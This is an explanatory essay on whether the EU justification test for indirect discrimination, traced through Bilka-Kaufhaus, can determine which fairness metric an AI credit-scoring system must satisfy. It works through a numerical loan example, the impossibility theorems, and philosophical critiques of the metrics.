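# Can the EU justification test for indirect discrimination decide which fairness metric an AI system must satisfy?

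## The legal test and the fairness metrics

Under European Union (EU) law, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. A fairness metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors across two groups of people. Judges developed the legal concept for rules that people write and apply, such as a minimum height for police recruits, while computer scientists devised fairness metrics for systems that use predictions to sort people.

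The legal test and the fairness metrics now often apply to the same decision. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) notes that banks can use artificial intelligence (AI) to grant or refuse consumer credit, employers to select job applicants, and public bodies to decide who gets housing assistance or unemployment benefits. An engineer at such a bank can calculate many fairness metrics, but the bank's lawyer has a single legal test, which contains no numbers.

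### Indirect discrimination in EU law

The test appears in Article 2(2)(b) of the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which deals with racial and ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs where an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice" would put people of a racial or ethnic origin "at a particular disadvantage compared with other persons". The ban does not apply if a legitimate aim objectively justifies the measure and the means of achieving that aim are "appropriate and necessary". The phrase "provision, criterion or practice" is broad and easily covers a cut-off score for loans.

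A directive is an EU law that member states must write into national law. In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) list four main equality directives. Besides Directive 2000/43, these include Directive 2000/78, which covers discrimination in employment based on religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Directive 2006/54 covers sex discrimination in employment, and Directive 2004/113 covers sex discrimination in access to goods and services. All four set minimum standards, so a member state may protect more people or extend protection to more settings.

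Protection therefore varies by sector. It is widest at work, where the directives cover all six grounds: racial or ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, they cover only racial or ethnic origin and sex. Directive 2000/43 also applies to education, social protection and healthcare, whereas Directive 2004/113 excludes education, advertising and the media. Someone refused a bank loan can therefore claim discrimination based on ethnic origin or sex, but not age or disability unless national law goes further. None of the four directives covers income or social background, although many people would think of these first when a credit score seems unfair. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a longer, open-ended list of grounds, but people can use it only in matters that other EU law already covers, as *Indirect discrimination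 under Directives 2000/43 and 2000/78* (Tobler, 2022) explains.

Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. A bank that marks applicants down because they are women discriminates directly, and it has almost no defence beyond a short list of exceptions (wider for age than for most other grounds). Indirect discrimination depends on a rule's effects, regardless of intent. A rule that police recruits must be at least 1.70 metres tall does not mention sex, but it shuts out far more women than men, and the EU's Court of Justice treated it as indirect discrimination in *Kalliri*.

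The line between direct and indirect discrimination is not always clear. The Court of Justice treats a criterion that is inseparable from a protected characteristic as the characteristic itself, so rejecting someone for being pregnant is direct sex discrimination. Weerts and colleagues discuss a recruitment tool that Amazon was developing in 2017, which penalised CVs for phrases such as the name of a women's chess team. They think a court could classify this as either direct or indirect discrimination. The classification matters because the defendant can argue that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means only if the discrimination is indirect.

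Under Article 8 of Directive 2000/43, the burden of proof shifts during the case. The claimant must first establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, known as a prima facie case. The defendant must then prove that there was no breach. States need not apply this rule where the court itself investigates the facts, and it does not apply to criminal procedures. Statistics can help the claimant, but Tobler notes that EU law does not require them, though national law may.

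A court that follows the whole test works through five questions:

1. Particular disadvantage: does the measure hit the protected group harder than other people? The claimant has to make this plausible, and everything after it is for the defendant.
2. Legitimate aim: does the measure serve an acceptable purpose that has nothing to do with the protected characteristic? There is no closed list of such purposes, but saving money is not enough on its own.
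3. Suitability: does the measure in fact help to achieve the aim? This is the word "appropriate" in the directives.
4. Necessity: would some other measure, with less effect on the protected group or none, do the job as well? If so, the defendant should have used it.
5. Proportionality in the narrow sense: even if nothing milder would work, is the harm excessive compared with the aim?

Only the first four come directly from the directive's definition. Tobler lists the fifth under the heading "Rarely". Tobler finds that, in practice, the Court of Justice readily accepts most aims, and that defendants have a harder time showing that their means are appropriate and necessary.

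### Bilka-Kaufhaus and the origin of the test

The formula an employer has to meet to justify indirect discrimination comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986), a dispute over a shop assistant's pension. Weerts and colleagues credit the case with introducing indirect discrimination into EU law. Tobler traces the idea further back, to judgments on migrant workers from 1969 onwards, and before them to American, British and Irish law.

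Karin Weber von Hartz worked for Bilka, a German department store company, from 1961 to 1976, full time at first and part time from October 1972. According to the judgment, reprinted in the German feminist law journal STREIT (1986), Bilka gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years out of 20. Weber von Hartz had not, so she received no company pension. She argued that the condition disadvantaged women, who were more likely than men to have to work part time to look after a family.

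Bilka replied that full-time staff involved lower overheads and could cover all of its opening hours. It also argued that the scheme could not discriminate against women, because women made up 72 per cent of the workforce but had received 81.3 per cent of the company pensions up to 1980. Even in this early case, the two sides were measuring different things.

The British government also made a more basic objection, that the equal-pay rule in the EU's founding treaty applied only where the employer intended to discriminate. *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Darmon* (Darmon, 1985), a court adviser's advice to the judges before they ruled, records this argument.

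The judges held that leaving part-timers out of a pension scheme breaks the equal-pay rule if it affects far more women than men, whether or not the employer intended this, unless the employer shows objective reasons unrelated to sex. In the English wording of the case note *Bilka-Kaufhaus v Webers Von Hartz*, the employer's measures must "correspond to a real need on the part of the undertaking", be appropriate for achieving its objectives, and be "necessary to that end". Measures that meet all three conditions are not unlawful merely because they affect far more women. The judges rejected Weber von Hartz's further argument that an employer must design its pension scheme around the difficulties of people with family responsibilities.

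The Court of Justice did not say whether Bilka had met the formula. The case was a request for a preliminary ruling, in which a national court asks the Court of Justice what EU law means. The answer binds courts in every member state, but the national court finds the facts and applies the law to them.

Germany's Federal Labour Court did that five months later, in a judgment also printed in STREIT (1987). It found, from Bilka's own figures, that the full-time condition affected women ten times as heavily as men. A lower court had accepted Bilka's "preference" for full-time staff as sufficient, but the Federal Labour Court required a need that the employer could prove, and it found none. More than a fifth of Bilka's staff had always worked part time, and part-timers are useful in a department store because of its long opening hours and rush periods.

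Bilka also argued that its part-timers were mostly unwilling to work on Saturdays. The court pointed out that the pension rule treated Saturday work exactly like any other part-time work, so it gave nobody a reason to work Saturdays. The court also doubted that a pension decades away would persuade young women with families to take full-time jobs, and Weber von Hartz won her right to the pension.

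Having enough shop staff on Saturdays is a good aim, but the court did not need to weigh it against equality for women because the rule did nothing to achieve it. Although the legal test contains no numbers, the court could use it to reject a specific rule once it had a specific aim and some facts about the business.

### Fairness metrics

To build a system that predicts whether people will repay a loan, developers need past cases with labels. A label is the recorded outcome they train the model to predict, here "repaid" or "did not repay". A label that looks neutral can still disadvantage a group. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a company that wants software to find good employees and defines a good employee as one who is rarely late. If people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work, and so arrive late more often, that label counts against them even when they do the job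 better. Repayment is a more natural label for a loan than punctuality is for a good worker, but somebody still chose to use it.

Once there is a label, every decision falls into one of four categories. Suppose that, of 100 loan applicants, 60 would repay and the bank approves 50.

| | Would repay | Would not repay |
|---|---|---|
| Bank approves | True positives (TP): 45 | False positives (FP): 5 |
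| Bank refuses | False negatives (FN): 15 | True negatives (TN): 35 |

"Positive" means that the applicant gets the favourable decision, and "true" or "false" means that the decision does or does not match the label. The base rate, the share of the group who would repay, is 60 per cent. The approval rate is 50 per cent. Of the 60 people who would repay, the bank approves 45, a true positive rate of 75 per cent. Of the 40 who would not, it approves 5, a false positive rate of 12.5 per cent. Of the 50 people who get a loan, 45 (90 per cent) repay it.

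A fairness metric compares one or more of these rates between two groups. The table below lists the standard metrics and, for each, the complaint an applicant from the worse-off group might make when the rates differ.

| Metric | What must be equal in both groups | The complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The share of all applicants who get a loan: (TP + FP) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) | "People like me get fewer loans." |
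| Equal opportunity | The share of those who would repay who get a loan: TP / (TP + FN) | "People like me who would repay are refused more often." |
| Equalised odds | The equal opportunity rate, and also the share of those who would not repay who get a loan: FP / (FP + TN) | "The bank's mistakes go against my group and in favour of the other one." |
| Predictive parity | The share of those with a loan who repay it: TP / (TP + FP) | "People like me seem to need a better record than others to get the same loan." |
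| Calibration | The probability of repayment at any given score s: P(repays \| score = s) | "People with my score repay more often in my group than in the other, so the score undersells us." |

Equal opportunity and predictive parity are easy to confuse because both fractions have the same 45 people in the numerator, but their denominators differ. Equal opportunity uses the share of people who would repay whom the bank approves, which is how a creditworthy applicant would look at it. Predictive parity uses the share of approved applicants who repay, which is closer to how the bank would look at it. The complaint in the table is also weaker for predictive parity than for the others. If approved applicants from one group repay more often, the bank may have held them to a higher standard, but it may instead have applied the same standard to everyone and had more very safe applicants in that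 group.

Calibration concerns the score itself, before anyone sets a cut-off. Of the applicants who score 0.7, the same proportion should repay in each group, and if the score is also accurate, that proportion will be 70 per cent. Weerts and colleagues observe that calibration measures whether a score means the same thing for everybody, rather than how loans and refusals are distributed.

They also identify the assumptions behind the other metrics. Anyone who insists on demographic parity assumes that the label should not decide who deserves the benefit, perhaps because the records are biased, or because they accurately reflect past injustice that the lender ought not to carry forward. Anyone who chooses equalised odds lets the label justify a difference in approval rates, and so accepts both the label and the circumstances it records.

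Conditional demographic parity lies between these positions. It requires equal approval rates only among people who are alike in some chosen respect r, such as their type of employment contract, so P(approved | r) must be the same in both groups. Weerts and colleagues give the example of university admissions, where one might compare men and women within each programme because some programmes are harder to get into. They trace this kind of metric to the legal idea of objective justification. Somebody still has to decide which respects are acceptable, because the formula doesn't determine this.

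A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but never whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. In practice, the bottom row of the first table is therefore an estimate. Equal opportunity and equalised odds depend on that estimate, unlike demographic parity and predictive parity.

### The question

Choosing a fairness metric means deciding what should be equal, and Weerts and colleagues point out that discrimination law raises much the same question. *Law*, a web chapter that adapts their paper, advises computer scientists not to expect a fairness metric or a threshold value in any statute. A bank cannot avoid the choice by satisfying every metric, because several of the best known are incompatible when base rates differ between groups.

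Weerts and colleagues conclude that legal compliance "cannot translate into a single threshold or fairness metric". This seems right as a statement about all systems at once. But the Federal Labour Court did not need a general threshold to reject Bilka's pension rule, only to know what the rule was for, whether it worked, and what else Bilka could have done. The narrower question is whether the EU's justification test can decide which fairness metric a particular AI system must satisfy, given its known aim and effects on two groups, when the choice cannot be made mathematically.

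## Why the metrics conflict and what mathematics leaves open

When one group repays more often than the other, arithmetic usually prevents a bank from satisfying every fairness metric at once.

### A loan example

Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a bank for a loan. The bank's model sorts them into three score bands. In both groups, 90 per cent of people in the high band would repay, 50 per cent in the middle band, and nobody in the low band. The score is therefore calibrated, since people in the same band are equally likely to repay whichever group they belong to. But the groups are spread differently across the bands.

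| Score band | Would repay | Group A: applicants | Group A: would repay | Group B: applicants | Group B: would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 800 | 720 | 500 | 450 |
| Middle | 50% | 160 | 80 | 300 | 150 |
| Low | 0% | 40 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Total | | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 | 600 |

The base rates are 80 per cent in group A and 60 per cent in group B. A repaid loan earns the bank 100 and a default costs it 400, so the bank breaks even on an applicant with an 80 per cent chance of repaying. On average it gains 50 on each high-band loan and loses 150 on each middle-band loan.

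The bank considers three policies. All of them approve the high band in both groups and refuse everyone else in group A, but they differ in how they treat the middle band of group B:

- Policy 1 approves none of these 300 people.
- Policy 2 approves 180 of them, chosen at random.
- Policy 3 approves all 300.

The table below gives the results. Predictive parity compares the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of approved applicants who repay.

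| | Group A, all policies | Group B, Policy 1 | Group B, Policy 2 | Group B, Policy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 80% | 50% | 68% | 80% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 90% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 40% | 12.5% | 35% | 50% |
| PPV | 90% | 90% | 79.4% | 75% |
| Bank's profit from both groups | | 65,000 | 38,000 | 20,000 |
| Metric satisfied | | Predictive parity | Equal opportunity | Demographic parity |

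Policy 1 makes the most money and applies one cut-off to everybody, but it refuses a quarter of the people in group B who would repay, compared with a tenth of those in group A. Policy 2 removes that difference at a cost of 27,000. It narrowly fails to satisfy equalised odds because the false positive rates are still 40 and 35 per cent. Policy 3 gives the groups equal approval rates, but a creditworthy applicant is more likely to be approved in group B than in group A, and a quarter of the approved applicants in group B default.

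Each policy makes group B match group A on only one of the four rates. Policies 2 and 3 also treat middle-band applicants differently depending on their group, which raises a separate legal problem.

### Why equal PPV means unequal errors

The conflict between predictive parity and equalised odds follows from an equation in Chouldechova (2017), *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. The derivation starts from one group of N applicants with base rate p.

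1. Np of them would repay, and the bank approves a share TPR of these, so the number of true positives is N × p × TPR.
2. N(1 − p) of them would not repay, and the bank approves a share FPR of these, so the number of false positives is N × (1 − p) × FPR.
3. PPV is true positives divided by all approvals. Rearranging this, the number of false positives equals the number of true positives × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

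Putting the first two expressions into the third and cancelling N gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Under Policy 1, this comes to 4 × 1/9 × 0.9 = 40 per cent for group A and 1.5 × 1/9 × 0.75 = 12.5 per cent for group B, as in the table.

Suppose the bank wants PPV and TPR to be the same in both groups. The last two terms are then identical, and only p/(1 − p), the odds that a member of the group would repay, can differ. These odds are 4 in group A and 1.5 in group B, so group A's false positive rate has to be about 2.7 times group B's. A better model can't change this, because p describes the applicants.

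The argument does not hold if PPV is 100 per cent, because there are then no false positives in either group, whatever their base rates. To use this exception, the bank would have to lend only to people who are certain to repay, and none of its three bands consists of such people.

Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. In ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, the reoffending rate was 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Because these base rates differ, a tool that satisfies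 predictive parity must have unequal error rates, so both sides' figures could be correct.

In that case, "positive" means a high-risk rating, so it is the unfavourable result rather than the favourable one. A false positive there is a defendant whom the court may punish more harshly for a crime that never happens, whereas at the bank it is a borrower who gets a loan and defaults. The equation is the same, but a high false positive rate is a much more obvious grievance for a defendant than for a borrower.

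Moving the cut-off doesn't help either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50 and 30 per cent. The gap in error rates does not close at any threshold.

### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's equation is about yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores behind them. They consider three conditions:

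- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a score of 0.9, 90 per cent have the predicted outcome, and likewise for every other score.
- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

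The loan figures can illustrate the proof. Let y be the average score of people who would repay and x the average score of people who would not. If the score is calibrated, the scores in each group must add up to the number of people who would repay. This gives 800y + 200x = 800 for group A and 600y + 400x = 600 for group B. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so the same x and y must satisfy both equations. The first simplifies to x = 4(1 − y) and the second to x = 1.5(1 − y). The only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so everyone who would repay scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions.

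The bank's actual score is far from perfect. Among people who would repay, the average score is 0.86 in group A and 0.80 in group B. Among people who would not repay, it is 0.56 in group A and 0.30 in group B. So creditworthy people in group B get lower scores on average than creditworthy people in group A, even though every score is an accurate estimate for the people who receive it. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this limit applies however the scores are produced, so a loan officer who estimated risks by hand would face it too.

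Demographic parity also conflicts with equalised odds. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. If TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, as equalised odds requires, the difference in approval rates is the difference in base rates multiplied by (TPR − FPR). With base rates 20 points apart, approval rates can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the bank is equally likely to approve people who would repay and people who wouldn't. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) analyses how this conflict depends on the base rates.

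### Settling for approximate equality

The results so far are about exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that approximate equality is usually enough for practitioners and is much easier to achieve.

They first used a computer to count the combinations of FPR, false negative rate and PPV, in whole percentages, that are arithmetically possible for a given pair of base rates. When each metric had to be exactly equal for both groups, they found none unless the base rates were also equal. For base rates of 60 and 80 per cent, as in the loan example, they counted 11 combinations if each metric could differ by up to two percentage points between the groups, 243 at five points and 1,727 at ten.

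A combination that is arithmetically possible may still be a bad one for this bank. Its best band repays at 90 per cent, so its PPV cannot exceed that figure. With that limit, the bank can keep the gaps between the groups within five points on all three metrics only if it approves at most 35 per cent of the creditworthy applicants in group A and 40 per cent of those in group B, compared with 90 and 75 per cent under Policy 1. The gap in false positive rates then shrinks mainly because the bank makes very few loans. Policy 2 almost meets a ten-point tolerance without any changes, with gaps of 0 points in TPR, 5 in FPR and 10.6 in PPV.

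Bell and colleagues also tested five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams and Taiwanese loans, which they used for 16 prediction tasks. For each task they chose a characteristic such as sex or race, and searched for a set of people to select that kept all three metrics close without lowering PPV. They found at least one such set in 29 of 32 cases. In the Taiwanese data, where default rates for men and women were only 3.3 points apart, they succeeded however many people they selected. In the Bangladeshi diabetes data, where the rates were 90 per cent for women and 45 per cent for men, they succeeded only when selecting between 5 and 10 per cent of people.

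This is encouraging when base rates differ modestly. But the search used the recorded outcomes, so it showed only that a suitable set of people existed. Picking them out in advance is harder, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find a model that would do so. Hsu, Mazumder and colleagues had already addressed part of this problem in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, with a method that optimises for demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity together.

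Dai and Xiao (2025) take the result further in *Embracing Contradiction*. They think developers should keep the conflicting metrics, because each reflects a moral view that somebody holds, and work out how much inconsistency is acceptable. (They describe Bell and colleagues' study as covering 18 datasets, but it used five.) Somebody would still have to set the tolerances, and setting a generous tolerance for one metric gives it less priority.

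There is also a limit to what a small tolerance can buy. Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that, for a yes-or-no decision, the following holds in each group:

TPR − FPR ≤ (gap in approval rates + larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR) / gap in base rates

The left-hand side measures how well the decision separates people who would repay from people who wouldn't, and it is zero for a lottery. Policy 3 lies exactly on the limit. It has no gap in approval rates and a gap of 10 points in both TPR and FPR, so the right-hand side is 10/20, or 50 per cent. The left-hand side is also 50 points in each group (90 − 40 in A and 100 − 50 in B). So if the bank insists on equal approval rates, it can't reduce the remaining 10-point gap without making its decisions less informative.

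Finally, a measured gap may be mostly noise. If a group has only 20 people who would not repay, a single decision moves its false positive rate by five percentage points. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, reports that standard metrics often flag gaps in small groups that are essentially noise, while fixed thresholds miss real gaps in larger groups. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and can be inconclusive when there is too little data.

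### Making the base rates equal

The conflicts would also disappear if the base rates were the same. A developer can equalise them in the training data by resampling, for instance by leaving out some of the people in group A who repaid, but this does not change who repays in future. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study by Sariola and colleagues, who equalised the base rates in hiring data in this way. Their results looked equal on traditional measures, but a disparity of about 10 per cent remained when they checked against data from audit studies, experiments that compare how employers respond to similar applicants from different groups.

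Equalising the real base rates is more promising, at least in theory. In *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, Penn and Patty (2026) model people who take the system into account when deciding how to behave. Each person can comply with some requirement, such as filing an honest tax return, at a personal cost. A favourable decision is worth r, the stakes in the model. Complying raises the chance of a favourable decision from FPR to TPR, so a person complies if the cost is no more than r × (TPR − FPR).

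This allows a designer to equalise TPR and FPR across the groups first, if necessary by making some decisions at random. The designer can then adjust r separately for each group until the same share of each complies. This makes the base rates equal, so predictive parity holds as well.

The drawback is that the same decision now has different consequences for people in different groups. Penn and Patty show that unequal stakes are unavoidable when compliance costs are higher across one group's whole distribution. In one of their examples, the average cost is 0 in one group and 1 in the other, with the same spread around the average. A bank facing such a difference would have to give group B better loans than group A, which replaces one complaint about unequal treatment with another. Where neither group's costs are higher throughout, equal stakes can be enough, although sometimes only by discouraging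 compliance in both groups.

The model also assumes that people can choose the outcome. Penn and Patty say that the model does not fit past behaviour or medical diagnoses. Loan repayment is partly a choice, because a borrower can budget more carefully but can't choose whether to be made redundant.

### No finite list is enough

Even if a bank satisfied every metric on its list, it could face a complaint based on another one. Smola and Smola prove that this is true of any finite list.

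In Smola and Smola's framework, a criterion compares the average of some quantity in the two groups. For demographic parity, the quantity is 1 if the bank approves the applicant and 0 if it doesn't. Infinitely many other quantities are possible, such as whether an applicant is both over 50 and approved. Smola and Smola represent the whole difference between the two groups' data as an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion checks one direction in that space, so a finite list leaves some directions unchecked. If the groups' data differ at all and every criterion on the list is satisfied, the arrow lies in an unchecked direction, and a criterion for that direction is violated. This holds even when the base rates are equal.

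The theorem is less damaging than it sounds because it uses a very strict idea of fairness, under which any difference between the groups' data counts as a problem, even one that nobody would complain about. Smola and Smola note that a finite list can be enough if people agree in advance on a limited class of criteria. A court decides a narrower question still. In *Bilka-Kaufhaus*, the judges had to assess one pension condition and its effect on women, not whether the company treated women fairly in every respect.

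*No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) finds three sources of inequality that do not depend on a conflict between metrics. Some groups contain more cases that are inherently hard to predict. Small groups supply less data to learn from, so a model can do worse on them even if the data are clean and a perfect rule exists. And a model may be too simple to capture a pattern that matters in only one group.

The loan example contains the first of these. Nobody can tell from the score which half of the middle band will repay, and group B has nearly twice as many people in that band. No policy based on this score can be more accurate than Policy 1, which still makes the wrong decision for 20 per cent of group B and 16 per cent of group A. Collecting more informative data on these applicants might reduce both figures, but changing the cut-off would not.

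### Which combinations are left

Yes-or-no decisions can sometimes satisfy more than one fairness metric, although the metrics are often said to be incompatible. The table below lists what the bank could do with its existing score if it wanted to satisfy more than one.

| Combination | Is it possible? | Bank's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equalised odds | No | – |
| Demographic parity and equalised odds | Only if approval has no connection with repayment | – |
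| Demographic parity, equal opportunity and predictive parity | No | – |
| Equal opportunity and predictive parity | Yes: follow Policy 1, but approve only about 667 of the 800 high-band applicants in group A | About 58,000 |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | Yes: follow Policy 1, but approve only 500 of the 800 high-band applicants in group A | 50,000 |
| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | Yes: follow Policy 2, and also approve 120 low-band applicants in group B | −10,000 |

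The third row holds because the true positives, as a share of the group, equal both the approval rate × PPV and p × TPR. If approval rates and PPV are the same in both groups but p is not, TPR has to differ. The pairs in the last three rows are possible because each metric uses only part of the information about the bank's decisions. Predictive parity, for instance, is calculated only from the applicants the bank approves. Smola and Smola prove that stricter versions of the metrics, which apply to the whole range of scores, conflict in every pair unless the score is useless or perfect.

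The equations allow three pairs, but none is attractive. Two require the bank to turn away good customers from group A without lending to any more people in group B, and the third requires it to lend to 120 people who are certain to default. The objection that these policies are wasteful or pointless rests on a judgement about what lending is for.

The equations also give no reason to prefer any of the original three policies. Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend how to resolve the conflict. Others do make recommendations, based on the purpose of the decision and who suffers from a mistake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates for a decision to detain someone, since each false positive is a person held who would not have offended.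 For a score that a doctor interprets, it recommends calibration. Smola and Smola would perhaps prioritise error rates in criminal justice and selection rates in hiring.

If the bank moves from Policy 1 to Policy 2, 90 more people in group B get a loan and repay it, another 90 get a loan and default, and the bank earns 27,000 less. Anyone can check these figures, but they don't determine whether the bank has to make the change.

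## The argument for using the legal test, and its first two premises

The bank could turn to the EU justification test to settle what its figures leave open. Anyone who defends a rule with unequal effects already has to say what the rule is for and why nothing milder would do. A bank that prefers one fairness metric to another should be able to answer the same questions, so the test might serve as a template for choosing a metric. But "template" could mean three different things:

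- Selection: for a given system, working through the test leaves one metric that the system must satisfy. The bank might learn that it has to equalise true positive rates, and so adopt Policy 2.
- Exclusion: the test rules out some choices and leaves the rest open. The bank might learn that it cannot defend Policy 1, but not whether to replace it with Policy 2 or Policy 3.
- Ordering: the test fixes only which reasons the bank has to give, and in what order. Any of the three policies could be acceptable if the bank explained it properly.

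*Bilka-Kaufhaus* is an example of exclusion. Germany's Federal Labour Court rejected the department store's full-time condition without having to work out which pension scheme would be best. Exclusion and ordering would both help the bank's lawyer, but only selection would give the engineer a metric.

### The four premises

The argument for selection goes as follows:

1. Several fairness metrics each track a claim that matters.
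2. Choosing a metric is choosing a means to an aim, so a court can apply the justification test to that choice.
3. The steps of the test rank the candidate metrics without presupposing any of them.
4. At the end, one candidate survives.

Premise 1 ensures that there is a choice to make. If only one metric mattered, the bank should use it, and if none did, there would be no point in requiring any. Premise 2 gives the test something to apply to.

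Premise 3 rules out circular reasoning. If a court has to assume that equal approval rates are the right comparison before it can find a disadvantage, that assumption already favours demographic parity. Without premise 4, the argument supports only excluding some metrics.

### Premise 1: whether several metrics matter

Most people would accept that fairness means treating like cases alike, but this principle alone doesn't show which metrics matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* points out that the principle supports both sides of the COMPAS dispute. For the bank, two applicants could be alike because both would repay, which favours equal error rates, or because both have the same score, which favours calibration.

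The philosopher Brian Hedden thinks that hardly any of them are necessary for fairness. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes a predictor that seems perfectly fair and shows that it can violate almost every metric:

1. Everyone receives a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each has a label giving its true chance of landing heads.
2. Everyone then goes to room A or room B, again at random.
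3. The predictor reads the label and uses that number as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above 0.5 and tails if it is below.
4. Room A happens to contain 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4.
5. The coins land heads exactly as often as their labels imply. In room A, 9 of the 12 and 1 of the 8 get heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do.

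Half the people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal and the theorems about unequal base rates do not apply. The results still differ:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are right (PPV) | 75% | 60% |
| Share of all predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |
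| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Share of people with a given score who get heads | Equal to the score | Equal to the score |

The predictor violates ten of the eleven metrics Hedden considers, all except calibration (last row). Yet it ignores which room people are in, uses the one fact that matters, and is as accurate as any predictor could be. Hedden concludes that these ten metrics cannot be necessary for fairness, although violating one may still be evidence that something is wrong.

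The rooms differ because most people in room A are fairly clear cases, while everyone in room B is a borderline case. The loan example is similar, because a larger share of creditworthy people are in the middle band in group B than in group A.

Hedden accepts that the coin example differs from lending, because room membership has no history of oppression behind it and does not affect anyone's coin, whereas race and gender do affect the records that people bring to a lender. But Hedden argues that a single counterexample, however artificial, is enough to show that a condition is not necessary.

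That is correct, but premise 1 is only that several metrics track claims that matter, not that any metric is necessary for fairness. Suppose somebody had spent decades reserving the clearly labelled, heads-heavy coins for room A. People in room B could then use the same table to support a legitimate complaint, even if the predictor was not to blame.

Hedden's argument is also about predictions, rather than the decisions people base on them. Hedden says the harm from violating a metric depends on what happens to people after each kind of error. The best remedy may be to change how people act on the predictions, for instance by using different risk thresholds for different groups. In an indirect discrimination case, a court examines the bank's lending rule, which is a decision.

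Calibration is the only metric that Hedden's case doesn't count against, but it has critics too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection by Hu, who points out that everyone belongs to many groups. The bank's middle band is calibrated for group B as a whole, but perhaps 60 per cent of group B's women in that band would repay and only 40 per cent of its men. Only a perfectly accurate score is calibrated for every possible group, so a calibrated score need not "mean the same thing" for everyone.

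Lippert-Rasmussen adds in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people do not think a lack of calibration entails unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. Fleisher notes in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* that developers often achieve calibration simply by training a system to be accurate, so some researchers doubt that calibration is much use for detecting bias.

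#### Hellman on beliefs and decisions

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a measure of fairness by distinguishing beliefs from decisions. She argues that predictive parity helps people decide what to believe about someone with a given score, but that what they should do also depends on how harmful a mistake would be.

In one of Hellman's examples, a family finds a bat in the house. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies, but recommends injections anyway because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 per cent sure that John punched Bill. That is enough to hold John liable if Bill sues him, but not to convict him of a crime, because a wrongful conviction is much worse than a wrongful acquittal.

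Hellman therefore compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate, which shows how a system balances the two kinds of error. In the loan example, this ratio is 4 for group A (40 per cent divided by 10 per cent). For group B, it is 0.5 under Policy 1 and 3.5 under Policy 2. Under Policy 1, the bank seems to give group A the benefit of the doubt and deny it to group B.

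But Policy 1 has the same cut-off for both groups. Hellman concedes that the ratio depends partly on the mix of people in each group, so it can differ even when everyone faces the same standard, as in Hedden's two rooms, where it is 3 and 1. Hellman therefore treats a difference in the ratio as grounds for suspicion rather than as unfairness in itself.

The records may be wrong, as when arrests reflect where the police patrol as well as who commits crimes. The system may also compound an earlier injustice. If people who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend, a parole board could predict more accurately by counting the abuse against them, but this would make them suffer twice. Hellman thinks the duty to avoid compounding injustice can justify laws against practices with unequal effects. If so, unequal error rates can indicate a claim that discrimination law has good reason to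 recognise.

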